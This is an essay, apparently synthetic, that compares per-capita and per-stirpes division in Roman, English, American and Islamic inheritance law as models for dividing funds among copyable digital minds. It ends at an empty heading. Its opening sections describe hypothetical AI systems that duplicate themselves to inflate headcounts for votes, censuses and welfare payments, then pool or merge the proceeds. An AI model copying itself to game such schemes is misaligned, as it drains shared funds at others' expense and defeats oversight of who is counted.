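# Dividing by family branch or household instead of by head, and what it suggests for copied minds

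## Copied minds and the ways to divide a fund

Dividing a fund by head, or per capita, gives each person an equal share, so a family of eight collects twice as much as a family of four. The usual alternative gives each family branch or household the same amount, whatever its size, to divide among its members. When the fund is a dead person's estate, lawyers call this division by branch, or per stirpes. Lawmakers and officials have long used both methods for estates, farmland and subsidised grain, and their choice determines whether a large family gets more than a small one.

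Writers on digital minds have recently faced the same choice. A digital mind, roughly, is a computer system with enough of the outward marks of a mind that people might owe it something: lasting goals, a stable character, and the ability to learn and to navigate an environment. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses a similar definition. He calls such minds still largely hypothetical, but thinks there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, give or take several orders of magnitude. Philosophers dispute whether such systems could be conscious, and how much the answer matters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a system with no feelings could be a person in the political sense if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life.

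If some digital minds come to have claims on public money, they will pose a practical problem because they are software, which is easy to copy. This problem has little to do with their inner lives.

### Copying and the basic income

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with the hardware can make exact copies of a digital mind quickly and cheaply, so population growth that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *New in Draft* (2026) that even if each mind could be copied only once a year, the population could still double every year and grow a thousandfold in a decade.

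Paying or counting each mind equally rewards whoever makes the most copies. Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy machine that creates a million duplicates of itself just in time to register for an election, or the day before a census. The duplicates might also apply for healthcare subsidies and unemployment benefits. His earlier blog post, *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015), describes a simpler case in which a being splits into many, each part collects one cookie from the dole, and the parts then merge back into a single well-supplied individual.

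Shulman and Bostrom work through the problem using a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which people often propose as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. They choose it because it rests on a widely accepted principle, that the state should not discriminate when it pays out benefits, and they argue that this principle is enough to cause trouble. Far fewer people accept strict utilitarianism, which might require giving everything to whichever beings gain the most from it, so most would dismiss that result as a problem for utilitarians.

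The argument starts from the premise that digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the income as humans do. Suppose first that a fund F is divided equally among N recipients, so each gets F/N. If a human needs an amount h to live on, the stipend becomes too small for humans once N exceeds F/h. The number of recipients can keep growing well past that point, because a digital mind can probably live on a much smaller amount, d. As long as the stipend is larger than d, a new copy can live on it, so N can rise towards F/d as the stipend falls towards d. The government could instead hold the stipend at h, but it would then have to provide h for every new copy, and eventually no tax base could cover the total.

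Suppose, then, that the government gives up equal sums and rations the income on what Shulman and Bostrom call an "equal-benefits basis". One could take the phrase to mean that everyone ends up equally well off, in which case humans, who cost more to keep, would receive the larger payments. Their examples rule that reading out. They mean that a given benefit counts the same whoever receives it, so that money goes wherever it buys the most. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, the same energy buys either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. A government that weighs the months equally will pay for the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom's own comparison is starker still: money that would keep a human alive for one more day goes instead to a digital mind, which can live on it for a year. (The figures are illustrations.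 Nobody knows what a digital mind of human standing would cost to run.)

Equal stipends leave humans without enough to live on, and weighting benefits equally directs resources to digital minds instead. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding both outcomes requires some mixture of favouring humans and restricting how digital minds reproduce. In the later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) add that a universal safety net would need rules on reproduction in the short run, whereas a purely human population would need them only in the very long run.

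*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary on the first paper, objects that the paper conflates two ideas. One is that digital minds might outweigh humans because there are so many of them, and the other is that a single digital mind might get more out of a given resource than any human could. The objection is fair, and it clarifies the basic-income argument. The equal stipend fails because there are so many digital minds. Payments by benefit go to digital minds because they are cheap to run, and would do so even if there were only a few, at least until those few had all they could use. Counting groups instead of minds addresses only the problem of numbers.

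### What to count

Dividing a fund by head requires knowing how many heads there are, which for humans is nearly always obvious. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe that "one person, one vote" presupposes people whom an official can readily count. They doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons make up a system that copies itself at will and merges with its copies.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an everyday example of the difficulty, in which a household AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. It is unclear whether the house now contains one agent or eighteen. For legal liability, the paper would count agents by their goals, which it illustrates with a pair of human twins. If each twin cares only about herself, a court has to punish the right one. If both are content so long as either gets what she wants, punishing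 one achieves nothing, and the court should treat the pair as a single agent.

Others count by what is running. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) asks which individual is behind a conversation with a language model, and favours the model as it runs on that one conversation over the particular piece of hardware or the whole thread when several models take turns. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) treats each running instance as a separate subject, but allows that instances that share information might form a larger whole. For his forecast, Shiller counted roles, so one model on one cluster of chips that serves as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred.

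An administrator dividing a fund needs workable definitions more than a metaphysical theory. Here, an *instance* is one running copy of a digital mind, and a *lineage* is an original digital mind together with all the copies descended from it. The human counterparts are the *branch* and the *household*. A branch is one line of descent within a family, such as a daughter and all her descendants. A household is the people whom a scheme registers as one unit, whether or not they live together. English and American inheritance law has three rules for dividing an estate among descendants, and they differ in how they treat grandchildren.

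It is not always clear where one lineage ends and another begins. Schwitzgebel imagines two AI persons who have a child by blending their parameters, with some random variation. He places this kind of birth at one end of a continuum and exact duplication at the other. Someone would have to decide where on the continuum a new lineage begins, and that decision would affect who gets money, because under any rule that pays by group, a group that registers as two can collect twice.

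### Four rules and a worked example

Let F be the fund, B the number of groups with a claim on it, n the number of members in one group, and N the total number of members in all the groups. These are the basic rules:

| Rule | Total for the group | Share of each member |
|---|---|---|
| By head | F·n/N | F/N |
| By group | F/B | F/(B·n) |
| A sum a per head, up to a ceiling c per group | a·n or c, whichever is smaller | a, or c/n once the group reaches the ceiling |
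| Frozen share, fixed when the group had n₀ of N₀ members | F·n₀/N₀ | F·n₀/(N₀·n) |

Division by branch is the second rule with family branches as the groups. If the groups are lineages instead, the rule gives each one a *lineage share*, a single entitlement however many instances the lineage has. The ceiling rule may not spend the whole fund, but it never costs more than B·c, so a fund of F is large enough if the ceiling c is no higher than F/B. A *frozen share* stays the same after the base date even if the group's membership changes. The version in the table freezes a division by head, but an administrator could equally well freeze a division by group.

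Suppose ten lineages of one mind each share a fund of 1,000 units. Every mind gets 100 units, whether the fund is divided by head or by lineage. One lineage then makes 90 copies of its only member, so it has 91 of the 100 instances.

Dividing by head now gives each instance 10. The share of the lineage that copied itself rises from 100 to 910, and the share of each of the other nine falls from 100 to 10, though they have done nothing. Dividing by lineage keeps every lineage's share at 100, so each of the 91 instances in the copied lineage gets about 1.1.

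The first result shows the danger of *headcount inflation*, in which a group adds members, or claims to have them, to raise its total. Most of the gain comes from the early copies. The first raises the lineage's total from 100 to about 182, entirely at the expense of the other nine lineages, while the ninetieth adds less than one unit. If the other nine also make 90 copies each, every lineage is back at 100, and each of the 910 minds receives about 1.1 units. Nobody has gained anything, but a lineage that made no copies while the others did would have received less.

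The original mind loses by copying itself, because it used to receive 100 and now receives 10, the same as everybody else. Copying for money makes sense only if someone can collect the copies' income. The copies might share one set of goals and pool what they get, like the second pair of twins. They might merge again afterwards, like the being with the cookies. Or an owner might keep the payments. If the copies act independently and keep their own money, the incentive to copy is much weaker, although copying for any other reason would harm the other lineages just as much.

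The lineage share removes the gain from copying but creates the second danger, very unequal shares per mind. An instance in the copied lineage gets about one ninety-first of what a mind outside it gets. If running a mind costs two units, the outsiders live in luxury and the 91 instances cannot all stay running. The copies hardly seem to deserve this, since a copy does not choose to come into existence. Schwitzgebel thinks a duplicate seemingly deserves rights similar to the original's, partly because nobody should be able to create oppressed duplicates of themselves. Bostrom and Shulman similarly propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence in different ways. They add that equal status need not mean equal treatment in every respect, and that there may be practical reasons to treat copies differently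 under the law.

Sharing within the lineage has some intuitive appeal for private property. Schwitzgebel tentatively thinks that half of a duplicated person's money should probably go to the duplicate, and he does not suggest that anyone else should contribute. He is less comfortable about public benefits for duplicates, and concludes that we must "either risk chaos or treat them worse than they seem to deserve".

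These dangers take different forms under the other two rules. If the scheme pays 50 units per head up to a ceiling of 100 per lineage, each lineage of one draws 50 at the start. The lineage that copies itself gains 50 from the first copy and nothing from the next 89, and the other nine still draw 50 each. A frozen share with a base date before the copying gives the same figures as the lineage share. But if the base date falls after the copying, the copied lineage keeps its 910 units permanently, even if it deletes all 90 copies the next day.

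### Why look at human schemes

The literature on digital minds argues mostly from invented cases. Shulman and Bostrom propose checking such arguments by asking whether we could endorse the same arrangement for non-digital minds in analogous circumstances. They suggest that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor, societies would surely restrict the practice, because otherwise it would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Constitutions would also change if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves. Rules that would be acceptable for humans with such powers may then be acceptable for digital minds that have them.

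That test still relies on imagining how people would judge a situation nobody has been in, but people have been in milder versions of it. Families grow at different rates, and they can often describe themselves to an official in more than one way. For centuries, legislators, judges and village officials have had to decide whether a larger family should get more. Their rules survive, along with some of their reasons and a record of how people responded.

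An obvious weakness of the analogy is that human families grow slowly. Pregnancy is a burden, babies are expensive, and, as Schwitzgebel says, a baby cannot have babies for at least 15 to 20 years. A family that had children to enlarge its claim would wait a long time for a modest return. Relatives also differ and quarrel in ways that fresh copies of one mind may not. Human schemes can therefore show how people behave when the reward for extra members is small and slow, and any effect found under those conditions should interest those who expect copying to be cheap.

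## Inheritance by family branch in English and American law

When someone dies without a will, or *intestate*, the law determines who inherits and in what shares. If all of a widow's children outlive her, they usually share equally. Dividing the estate is harder when some of her children died before her and left children of their own. If one dead son left one child and another left three, a legislature has to decide whether the second family should get more. American states still disagree about this, and all their rules descend from a Roman law nearly 1,500 years old.

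### From Justinian to the American colonies

In 543 the emperor Justinian replaced the older Roman law of intestacy with a single enactment, his 118th Novel (a "novel" was a new law issued after his main codes). It puts descendants before all other relatives. If a son or daughter has already died, the grandchildren take their parent's place and together receive the share the parent would have had, "no matter what their number may be" (in the English translation printed in *The Civil Law*). Justinian remarks that earlier law already called this succession per stirpes.

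He also divided by head, but among other relatives. Brothers and sisters who inherited alongside a surviving parent took equal shares with that parent. Nephews and nieces could stand in for their dead parent, but no more distant relative could stand in for anyone. If only cousins or more distant relatives survived, those nearest in degree shared by head.

The English Parliament enacted a similar scheme in *The Statute of Distribution* of 1670. It covered goods, chattels and money owed to the dead person, while land passed to the "heir at law", usually the eldest son. The widow took a third. The rest went "by equall portions" to the children and to those who "legally represent" any child who had died. Among more distant relatives, representation stopped at the children of brothers and sisters, as it had under Justinian. A child whom the parent had already set up in life with money or property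 received only enough to make their total equal to the other children's, though the heir at law did not have to count the land he inherited.

The colonists brought this scheme to America. Maryland's assembly copied the clause on children and their representatives almost word for word, as the Maryland State Archives' *Proceedings and Acts of the General Assembly, September, 1704-April, 1706* show. As late as 1958, a drafting committee of the North Carolina General Statutes Commission linked the state's intestacy law to the English statute.

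It remained unclear how to divide an estate when all the children are dead and only grandchildren survive. The grandchildren might still take their parents' shares, so that an only child gets more than each of three siblings, or they might share equally because they are all equally closely related to the deceased. *Issues about Issue* (Halbach, 1983), a study of legal problems in gifts to groups of relatives, notes that courts were still arguing over this in the twentieth century, some of them drawing on the 1670 statute and even Roman law. Three rules came out of the argument.

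### The three rules as procedures

Wisconsin's statute, which FindLaw publishes, defines all three side by side. Each is a set of instructions for whoever settles the estate.

Under strict per stirpes, the administrator starts with the dead person's children. She makes one equal share for each living child and one for each dead child who left living descendants. A living child keeps his share. A dead child's share goes down to that child's own descendants, and she divides it among them by the same method, repeating this until she reaches living people. She starts at the children's level even if no child is alive, a point that the drafters of the Uniform Probate Code clarified in 1993 in their comment on *Section 2-709. Representation; Per Capita at Each Generation; Per Stirpes*. (The Code is a model statute, which states may adopt in whole or in part.)

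Before 1990, the Code's own rule for intestacy differed from strict per stirpes only in its starting point. Wisconsin calls this rule "modified per stirpes". The administrator makes the first division at the generation nearest to the dead person that has at least one living member. If every child is dead, she starts with the grandchildren. After that, each dead descendant's share passes down that descendant's own branch.

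Per capita at each generation has been the Code's rule since 1990. It starts the same way as the older Code rule, but the administrator pools all the dead members' shares instead of sending each one down a separate branch. She then divides the pool among their descendants as though they all descended from one person. If some of those descendants are also dead, she pools their shares again at the next level.

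Under every one of these rules, the administrator ignores anyone who has died without leaving living descendants, and nobody receives a share if an ancestor between them and the person whose estate is being divided is still alive. Hawaii's statute, *Representation; per capita at each generation; per stirpes*, contains both provisions.

### One family, four outcomes

The official comment printed with the Massachusetts General Laws' *Representation* section compares the rules using an invented family. G, who had three children (A, B and C), has died intestate with no surviving spouse. A has three children (U, V and W), B has one (X), and C has two (Y and Z). All six grandchildren are alive. The examples differ in which of G's children died before G.

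| Children who died before G | Strict per stirpes | Code before 1990 | Per capita at each generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C: 1/3 each | A, B, C: 1/3 each | A, B, C: 1/3 each |
| A | B, C: 1/3 each; U, V, W: 1/9 each | B, C: 1/3 each; U, V, W: 1/9 each | B, C: 1/3 each; U, V, W: 1/9 each |
| A, B and C | U, V, W: 1/9 each; X: 1/3; Y, Z: 1/6 each | All six grandchildren: 1/6 each | All six grandchildren: 1/6 each |
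| A and B | C: 1/3; X: 1/3; U, V, W: 1/9 each | C: 1/3; X: 1/3; U, V, W: 1/9 each | C: 1/3; U, V, W, X: 1/6 each |

The choice of rule rarely matters, as the first two rows show. All three rules give the same result if at most one child has died, because pooling requires the shares of at least two dead children.

In the third row, strict per stirpes gives X three times as much as U because X has no siblings, although both are grandchildren of G and both have lost a parent. The other two rules divide the estate first among the grandchildren and treat all six alike.

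In the last row C is alive, so all three rules make their first division among the children, and the older Code rule again gives the same result as strict per stirpes. Under both, X again gets 1/3 and U gets 1/9. Under per capita at each generation, C still takes 1/3, but the shares of A and B are combined, and four grandchildren split the 2/3 equally.

Under strict per stirpes, A's three children would share a third of the estate and B's only child would take another third. With that pooling, A's children together receive half (3/6) and B's child receives a sixth. The rule therefore gives more to larger families, at least among the branches whose heads have died, even though lawyers classify it as a form of representation.

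Suppose G had *m* children, all of whom either survived G or left children, and *k* of them died before G. One of the dead children left *a* living children, and all the dead children together left *n*. Strict per stirpes gives that child's branch 1/*m* of the estate, while pooling gives it (*k*/*m*) × (*a*/*n*). The branch gains from pooling if *a* is larger than *n*/*k*, the average for the dead children's branches, and loses if it is smaller. In the last row of the table the average is two, so A's family of three gains and B's family of one loses. C's share is 1/3 however many children A left.

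A further generation can widen the gap. Suppose that A and B are dead as before, and that V and X have also died. V left two children and X left one. U and W take 1/6 each. The two remaining sixths go into a second pool, which the three great-grandchildren divide equally, so each gets 1/9. B's line gets 1/9 of the estate and A's gets 5/9. Under strict per stirpes, each line would have received a third, and X's child would have taken B's entire third.

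### Why a living parent blocks the children

Because of the rule about living ancestors, no grandchild in the first row of the table gets anything. A and B receive equal shares, even though A has three children and B has one. If A had a fourth child, A's share of G's estate would still be 1/3.

If every living descendant counted instead, the nine in the first row would each take 1/9, so A's household would get 4/9 and B's would get 2/9. A fourth child would raise the share of A's household to 5/10.

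Courts once divided some property by head. Halbach describes an old English presumption about wills and trusts, under which a gift to someone's "issue" meant equal shares for all living descendants, including children whose own parents were alive and also took shares. In his example, a woman is survived by two of her three children, eight grandchildren and six great-grandchildren. The presumption produces sixteen equal shares, so a living daughter gets 1/16. If the will had called for division per stirpes (by family branch), she would have received 1/3.

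Judges disliked the presumption of division by head almost from the start. One suspected in 1797 that in applying it he was "not acting according to the intention" of the person who made the will. New York's courts inherited the rule and tried for decades to avoid it, relying on the slightest hint in a will that the testator had wanted something else. Some refused to divide by head even where the will said "equally". In 1919 an appellate court found no such hint, so it applied the rule but urged the state's highest court to abandon it. The highest court affirmed without an opinion. In 1921 the legislature made division by branch (per stirpes) the presumption for descendants of unequal degree. Two later courts still disagreed about whether a statute on "issue" also covered "descendants".

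Halbach takes the flood of lawsuits as a sign that the rule is thoroughly unsound. Lawsuits are a skewed sample, since families satisfied with the result had no reason to sue. But the judges who complained had read many such wills, and it is hard to believe that many grandparents meant a baby to receive as much as the baby's mother from the same fund.

With the living-ancestor rule in place, extra children can enlarge a family's inheritance only in unusual circumstances. Under per capita at each generation, A's fourth child would increase the share of G's estate going to A's branch only if A died before G and at least one of A's siblings also did, leaving children. (The older Code rule would have the same effect if all of G's children were dead.) A sensible person would not have a baby in the expectation of a larger inheritance under these conditions.

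### Reasons for the rules

The oldest reason for dividing by branch, and the one Justinian's text relies on, is that grandchildren take their dead parent's place. The share belonged in some sense to the parent, and the number of people who divide it doesn't affect what anyone else receives. Not every legal system accepts this reasoning. In classical Islamic law, a living son of the deceased excludes from inheritance any grandchildren whose own father has died.

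American courts have also long favoured readings of a document that do not disinherit a whole line of descent, as Waggoner (1996) notes in *The Uniform Probate Code Extends Antilapse-Type Protection to Poorly Drafted Trusts*. This preference requires only that every surviving line get something, so distribution per capita at each generation satisfies it too. Justifying equal amounts for branches of different sizes requires the stronger idea that grandchildren together take exactly what their parent would have taken.

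Ordinary people seem to accept inheritance by family branch for children but not much further. *When Beneficiaries Predecease* reports a survey about wills in which a named beneficiary has died before the testator. In many states, the law passes the gift to the beneficiary's descendants, often even if the beneficiary was only a cousin. Where the beneficiary was a blood relative, most respondents wanted this substitution only for the testator's own children.

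A second reason is the owner's presumed wishes. American law lets people leave their property largely as they like, and intestacy rules apply when someone dies without a will. Mulder (1970), in *Intestate Succession Under the Uniform Probate Code*, called these rules in effect "an estate plan written for the decedent by his state legislature". On this view, the right choice between branch and head is whichever most people would have made, and a legislature could find that out with a good survey.

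The third reason is equality among people who are equally related to the dead person. A Massachusetts court wrote in 1931 that equal shares for grandchildren, where no children survive, express "the natural impulse of mankind". Halbach, who quotes the remark, thinks it may be too strong, but he agrees that by 1983 legislatures generally preferred equal shares in that case.

The argument for pooling starts from this third reason. The law professor Lawrence Waggoner proposed per capita at each generation in a 1971 article, as an alternative to the Code's existing rule, and was later the principal drafter of the 1990 revision that adopted it. The comment in the Massachusetts General Laws cites his article and gives the reasoning. The older Code rule was meant to treat equally related people equally, and it did so if all of G's children were dead, because all six grandchildren then took 1/6 each.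 But if C was alive, X's share rose to 1/3 and U's fell to 1/9, even though their relationship to G was the same. Whether an uncle or aunt is still alive seems a strange reason for one cousin to get three times as much as another. With pooling, each of A's and B's children gets 1/6 whether C is alive or dead.

An even odder consequence of some versions of the older rule was that a grandchild's share could grow because a cousin had died. Halbach describes a man whose son and daughter had both died, the son leaving one child and the daughter two. If all three grandchildren were living, a statute based on New York's wording gave each a third. If one of the daughter's children had also died, leaving children, a literal reading divided the estate by branch starting with the man's children, and the son's child received half. A California court felt bound to read such a statute literally in 1945,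 in a case about a trust set up by S. Clinton Hastings, a former chief justice of the state. Massachusetts judges had refused to do so in 1889 and kept the shares at a third.

The comment states that the 1990 rule "always provides equal shares to those equally related", which is not quite true. Y and Z are as closely related to G as U is, but they get nothing while C is alive. C may eventually leave them the money, but may also spend it. The general comment to the Code's *Part 1. Intestate Succession* is more precise and limits the claim of equal shares to grandchildren whose parent died before the intestate.

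A defender of strict per stirpes could add that it makes the cousins' shares depend less on the order in which people die. If A and B had lived a little longer than G, each would have inherited a third. If they had then left everything to their own children, X would have received 1/3 and U, V and W 1/9 each. Strict per stirpes gives the same shares, while pooling gives X half of what X would probably have received if B had outlived G. The two sides disagree about whether a grandchild's claim on the estate passes through the dead parent or runs directly to the grandparent. Both views are coherent, and I doubt that appealing to equality can settle the disagreement, since one side wants equal shares for branches and the other wants equal shares for grandchildren.

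### What people say they want

The drafters of the 1990 revision had some evidence of clients' wishes from a 1988 survey by Fellows of the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel, a body of lawyers who specialise in wills and trusts. According to the comment in the Massachusetts General Laws, 541 of the 761 responses (71.1%) favoured per capita at each generation, 145 (19.1%) favoured per stirpes, and 70 (9.2%) favoured the Code's existing rule.

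The margin is large, but these were clients of specialist lawyers, whereas intestacy law applies to people who leave no will. Clients may also repeat what their lawyers tell them. In 1970 a Chicago estate planner reported that his clients preferred division by families, which was then the law in Illinois. Richard Wellman answered that, in his experience, clients prefer whatever the lawyer presents as "normal" for secondary gifts to descendants. *Public Attitudes About Property Distribution at Death and Intestate Succession Laws* (1978) quotes the exchange. Wellman's objection applies equally to the 1988 figures.

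That work also reports a telephone survey of 750 members of the public in Alabama, California, Massachusetts, Ohio and Texas. It concludes that descendants in the same generation should share equally. Preferences differed little by age, education, income, wealth or occupation, so it is less likely that the lawyers' clients were unusual merely because they were richer. The two surveys have different weaknesses but similar results, so together they are fairly good evidence that most Americans would choose equal shares for grandchildren.

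More recent research mainly covers other questions. Listokin and Morley's *A Survey of Preferences for Estate Distribution at Death Part 2* reports on 9,000 American adults, who would give less to their parents than intestacy law does and more to siblings, extended relatives and friends. David Horton's review for Jotwell (2024) highlights the finding that people with wills would leave less to their spouses and partners than people without wills. The two groups may also differ about grandchildren, and if so, the 1978 survey is a better guide than the lawyers' survey.

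### Refusing a share to help one's children

An heir can sometimes change the count of heirs by refusing an inheritance, which lawyers call *disclaiming* it. The law then generally treats him as if he had died before the owner. The comment in the Massachusetts General Laws explains how a parent might exploit this.

In a smaller family, G had two children, A and B. A is alive and has two children. B is dead and left one child. A takes half of the estate, and B's child takes the other half.

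Now A disclaims. If the law treated A as dead when dividing the whole estate, no one in the children's generation would be living, so the first division would move down to the three grandchildren, who would each get 1/3. A's two children would together get 2/3 instead of the 1/2 A would have taken, and B's child would get 1/3 instead of 1/2. If A had nine children, disclaiming would raise his family's share to 9/10.

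The wording of the disclaimer section prevents this. Only the "disclaimed interest", meaning A's half, passes as if A had died first, and it goes to A's descendants. A's children therefore get 1/4 each and B's child keeps 1/2. The administrator sets the size of the shares while A still counts as alive, and the refusal changes only who receives A's share.

Strict per stirpes would not need this protection, because the first division is always among the children and A's half would go to A's children anyway. The danger arises under rules that move the starting point or pool the shares, and it arises more often with pooling. In the original family of three children, suppose that only B is dead and A disclaims. The older Code rule would give A's children only A's third, since C is alive and the division stays at the children's level. Under per capita at each generation, treating A as dead would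 pool A's third with B's, and A's three children would receive 1/2 of the estate instead of the 1/3 they get under the careful wording.

### Who counts as a descendant

A family could also gain by claiming a member it does not have. Under strict per stirpes the cost of a false grandchild falls on that grandchild's supposed siblings, who have every reason to object. Pooling spreads the cost to the cousins. (A false child of G takes from everyone under all three rules, and a false only child of a dead son can revive a branch that the administrator would otherwise have ignored.)

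Legislatures have worried most about claims of paternity. New York once let a child born outside marriage inherit from the father only if a court had declared paternity during the father's lifetime. This rule kept out real children as well as false claimants. The US Supreme Court upheld it in 1978, partly as a way to reduce fraudulent claims, although the father in that case had acknowledged "my son" in a notarised document. Four justices dissented. According to Halbach, they thought the rule made inheritance virtually impossible for children whose fathers had openly acknowledged and supported them. New York soon relaxed the rule. From 1979 it accepted a formal acknowledgment that the father had signed and filed, and from 1981 it also accepted clear and convincing evidence of paternity together with open acknowledgment.

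Adoption within a family creates a different problem, because one child might then have a place in two branches and collect a double share. Halbach suggests that wills and trusts disregard the later adoption.

### A single division and a yearly one

The administrator of an intestate estate divides a fixed sum once, among people who were alive at a particular time. A grandchild conceived years later cannot reopen the division. *The Statute of Distribution* made heirs wait a year for their money and give a bond to return part of it if unpaid debts came to light, but it did not provide for recounting the heirs. When an heir dies, his own heirs divide what he received, and over several generations this can break land into interests too small to use.

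When a trust pays out every year, the same quarrel recurs. Halbach imagines a woman who leaves a trust with about $24,000 of annual income, which the trustee may divide among her descendants as he sees fit. For tax reasons, everyone agrees at first that the money should go to the grandchildren, even though their parents are alive. Her son has one child and her daughter has four. The son thinks each family should get half, while the daughter thinks each grandchild should get a fifth.

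Under the son's plan, his child receives $12,000 a year and each of his sister's four children receives $3,000. Under the daughter's plan, all five grandchildren receive $4,800, which raises her family's total from $12,000 to $19,200. If she had a fifth child, her family would receive $20,000 and the son's child $4,000. As a compromise, the widower proposes giving each family half, except where a grandchild has a particular need, such as the cost of education. The trustee thinks any of these plans would be reasonable and wishes the will had specified one. The son has begun to regret passing up his own share.

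The family is fictional, but the example is useful because it removes two features that limit disputes in ordinary inheritance. A living parent no longer excludes a child, and the division repeats while the family can still grow. Each parent also prefers the principle that gives his or her own side more, though both may be sincere.

### The rules in force

These are all default rules, and people who make wills can choose another. Otherwise, the rule depends largely on where they live. Massachusetts divides an intestate's property per capita at each generation, as does Utah under the Utah Code. New York no longer uses its 1921 presumption. According to the Family Wealth Report, its default is now distribution "by representation", which treats members of the same generation alike, and this default also applies to wills signed since 1 September 1992 that do not specify otherwise. In England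 and Wales, the Administration of Estates Act 1925 still passes a dead child's share down that child's own branch.

States also define the terms differently. Wisconsin's statute, as published by FindLaw, uses "by representation" as another name for strict per stirpes. The Hawaii State Legislature defines the same phrase as pooling for documents signed after 1 January 1997. If G had left a will giving everything to "my descendants by representation", and A and B had died before G, B's only child would receive a third of the estate under Wisconsin's definition and a sixth under Hawaii's.

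## Orphaned grandchildren in Islamic inheritance law

Suppose a man dies leaving one living son and two grandsons by another son who died before him. Under every American rule, the grandsons share half the estate. Classical Islamic law gives the living son the whole estate, apart from any fixed share due to a widow or parent, because a nearer heir excludes a more distant one. The rule is the same in Sunni and Shia law, as Huq notes in *Section 4 of the Muslim Family Laws Ordinance, 1961* (2010). Lawyers call such grandchildren "orphaned" even if their mother is alive.

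Sunni and Shia law differ when no son survives. In Huq's example, both of a man's sons died before him. One left three sons and the other left two. Shia law divides the estate by branch, as strict per stirpes does, so each grandson in the branch of three gets 1/6 and each in the branch of two gets 1/4. Sunni law treats all five grandsons as heirs in their own right and gives each 1/5, so the larger branch gets 3/5 of the estate.

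In Sunni law, a surviving aunt is less of an obstacle to orphaned grandchildren than a surviving uncle. The Qur'an fixes fractions for certain relatives, and the rest goes to the nearest relatives in the male line. An only daughter receives half, which leaves something for her dead brother's children. The exclusion rule is hardest on grandchildren who have a living uncle and on the children of a dead daughter, who rank behind almost all other heirs.

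### The case for excluding them

One argument for excluding orphaned grandchildren is that their father had no share of the estate to pass on. Islamic law identifies a person's heirs at the moment of death, and nobody has a claim before then, so a son who dies before his father never owned any of the estate. Mohmand, in *Inheritance Rights of Orphaned Grandchildren*, contrasts this with Hindu law, under which a right to inherit can arise at birth. Huq thinks the Islamic rule also protects the owner's life, like the rule that a murderer cannot inherit.

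This explains why the dead son inherits nothing, but not why a living uncle prevents the son's children from inheriting in their own right, as the five grandsons do when no uncle is alive. Defenders of the exclusion rely on nearness of kinship and on the belief that the Qur'an settled who inherits and how much. Ashraf and Shahnawaz, two Pakistani advocates, reply that the primary Islamic sources do not mention excluding these grandchildren.

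The practical defence of excluding orphaned grandchildren is that their grandfather can provide for them in a will. A Muslim may leave up to a third of his estate by will, in Sunni law normally only to people who are not already heirs. These grandchildren qualify because their uncle excludes them from inheriting. Their grandfather can also give them property while he is alive, but if he does neither, they get nothing.

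### Egypt's obligatory bequest

Egypt's Law of Wills of 1946 in effect makes a bequest to orphaned grandchildren when their grandparent did not. They receive what their parent would have inherited, up to a third of the estate. IslamQA, a website that answers questions on Islamic law, adds that the grandchild must not already be an heir, and that the grandfather must not already have given them the equivalent by gift or bequest. A dead daughter's children qualify but her later descendants do not, while a dead son's line continues through males. *A Comparative Study on Legislative Provisions for Obligatory Bequest* found that similar enactments in six Malaysian states cover grandchildren but no later descendants.

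In the opening example, the dead son would have taken half. The cap reduces this to a third, so the grandsons get 1/6 each and their uncle gets 2/3. If one of three sons had died, his share would have been a third and the cap would have made no difference. The cap matters in small families and in those where several children have died.

The cap also helps justify the law on religious grounds, because Islamic law already lets an owner leave up to a third of the estate to people who are not heirs, and the heirs inherit the rest. The memorandum explaining the law relies on an old view that a Muslim must leave something to relatives who do not inherit. Critics still think the law conflicts with the rules of inheritance, because the owner made no such bequest and the law sets its size by the share a dead heir would have had. They also dispute how to calculate it, because the statute is unclear.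 Khitam (2025) takes a more favourable view and suggests Egypt's inheritance reforms as a model for Indonesia.

### Pakistan's section 4

Pakistan went further in 1961. Under section 4 of the Muslim Family Laws Ordinance, the children of a dead son or daughter "shall per stirpes receive a share equivalent to the share" their parent would have received if alive. The section sets no cap, so the two grandsons get 1/4 each and their uncle gets half. Bangladesh, then part of Pakistan, kept the section after independence.

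The section gives grandchildren the share their dead parent would have taken, in a system where a son takes twice as much as a daughter. This produced an odd result in the estate of Shah Zaman, which came before the Peshawar High Court in a case reported in 1975. He left a daughter, Akbar Jan, and a granddaughter, Zarina Jan, whose father, Mir Afzal, had died before Shah Zaman.

Under classical Sunni law, the daughter starts with 1/2 and the granddaughter with 1/6. The remaining third goes to the nearest male-line relative, such as a brother of the dead man. If there is none, the two women divide that third in proportion to their shares and end up with 3/4 and 1/4.

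Section 4 divides the estate as if Mir Afzal were alive. As a son he would take 2/3, and his sister would take 1/3. His daughter receives his 2/3, twice as much as her aunt, although the aunt is a generation closer to the grandfather whose estate it is.

| Rule | Daughter | Dead son's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Sunni law, with a surviving brother of the dead man | 1/2 | 1/6 (the brother takes 1/3) |
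| Classical Sunni law, with no male-line relative | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Section 4 as worded | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Section 4 as the Supreme Court reads it | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Whether this is unfair to Akbar Jan depends on what her share is compared with. She gets exactly what she would have received if her brother had lived. But since he died, classical law would have given her more than twice as much if no male-line relative survived.

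Egypt's law avoids this result because the granddaughter is already an heir and so receives no bequest. Oddly, though, a second aunt would have raised Zarina Jan's share under that law from at most 1/4 to 1/3. If Shah Zaman had left two daughters, they would have used up the 2/3 that the Qur'an allots to daughters, and Zarina Jan would have inherited nothing. She would then have qualified for a bequest of her father's share, which would have been 1/2 but is capped at 1/3.

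### Three readings in the courts

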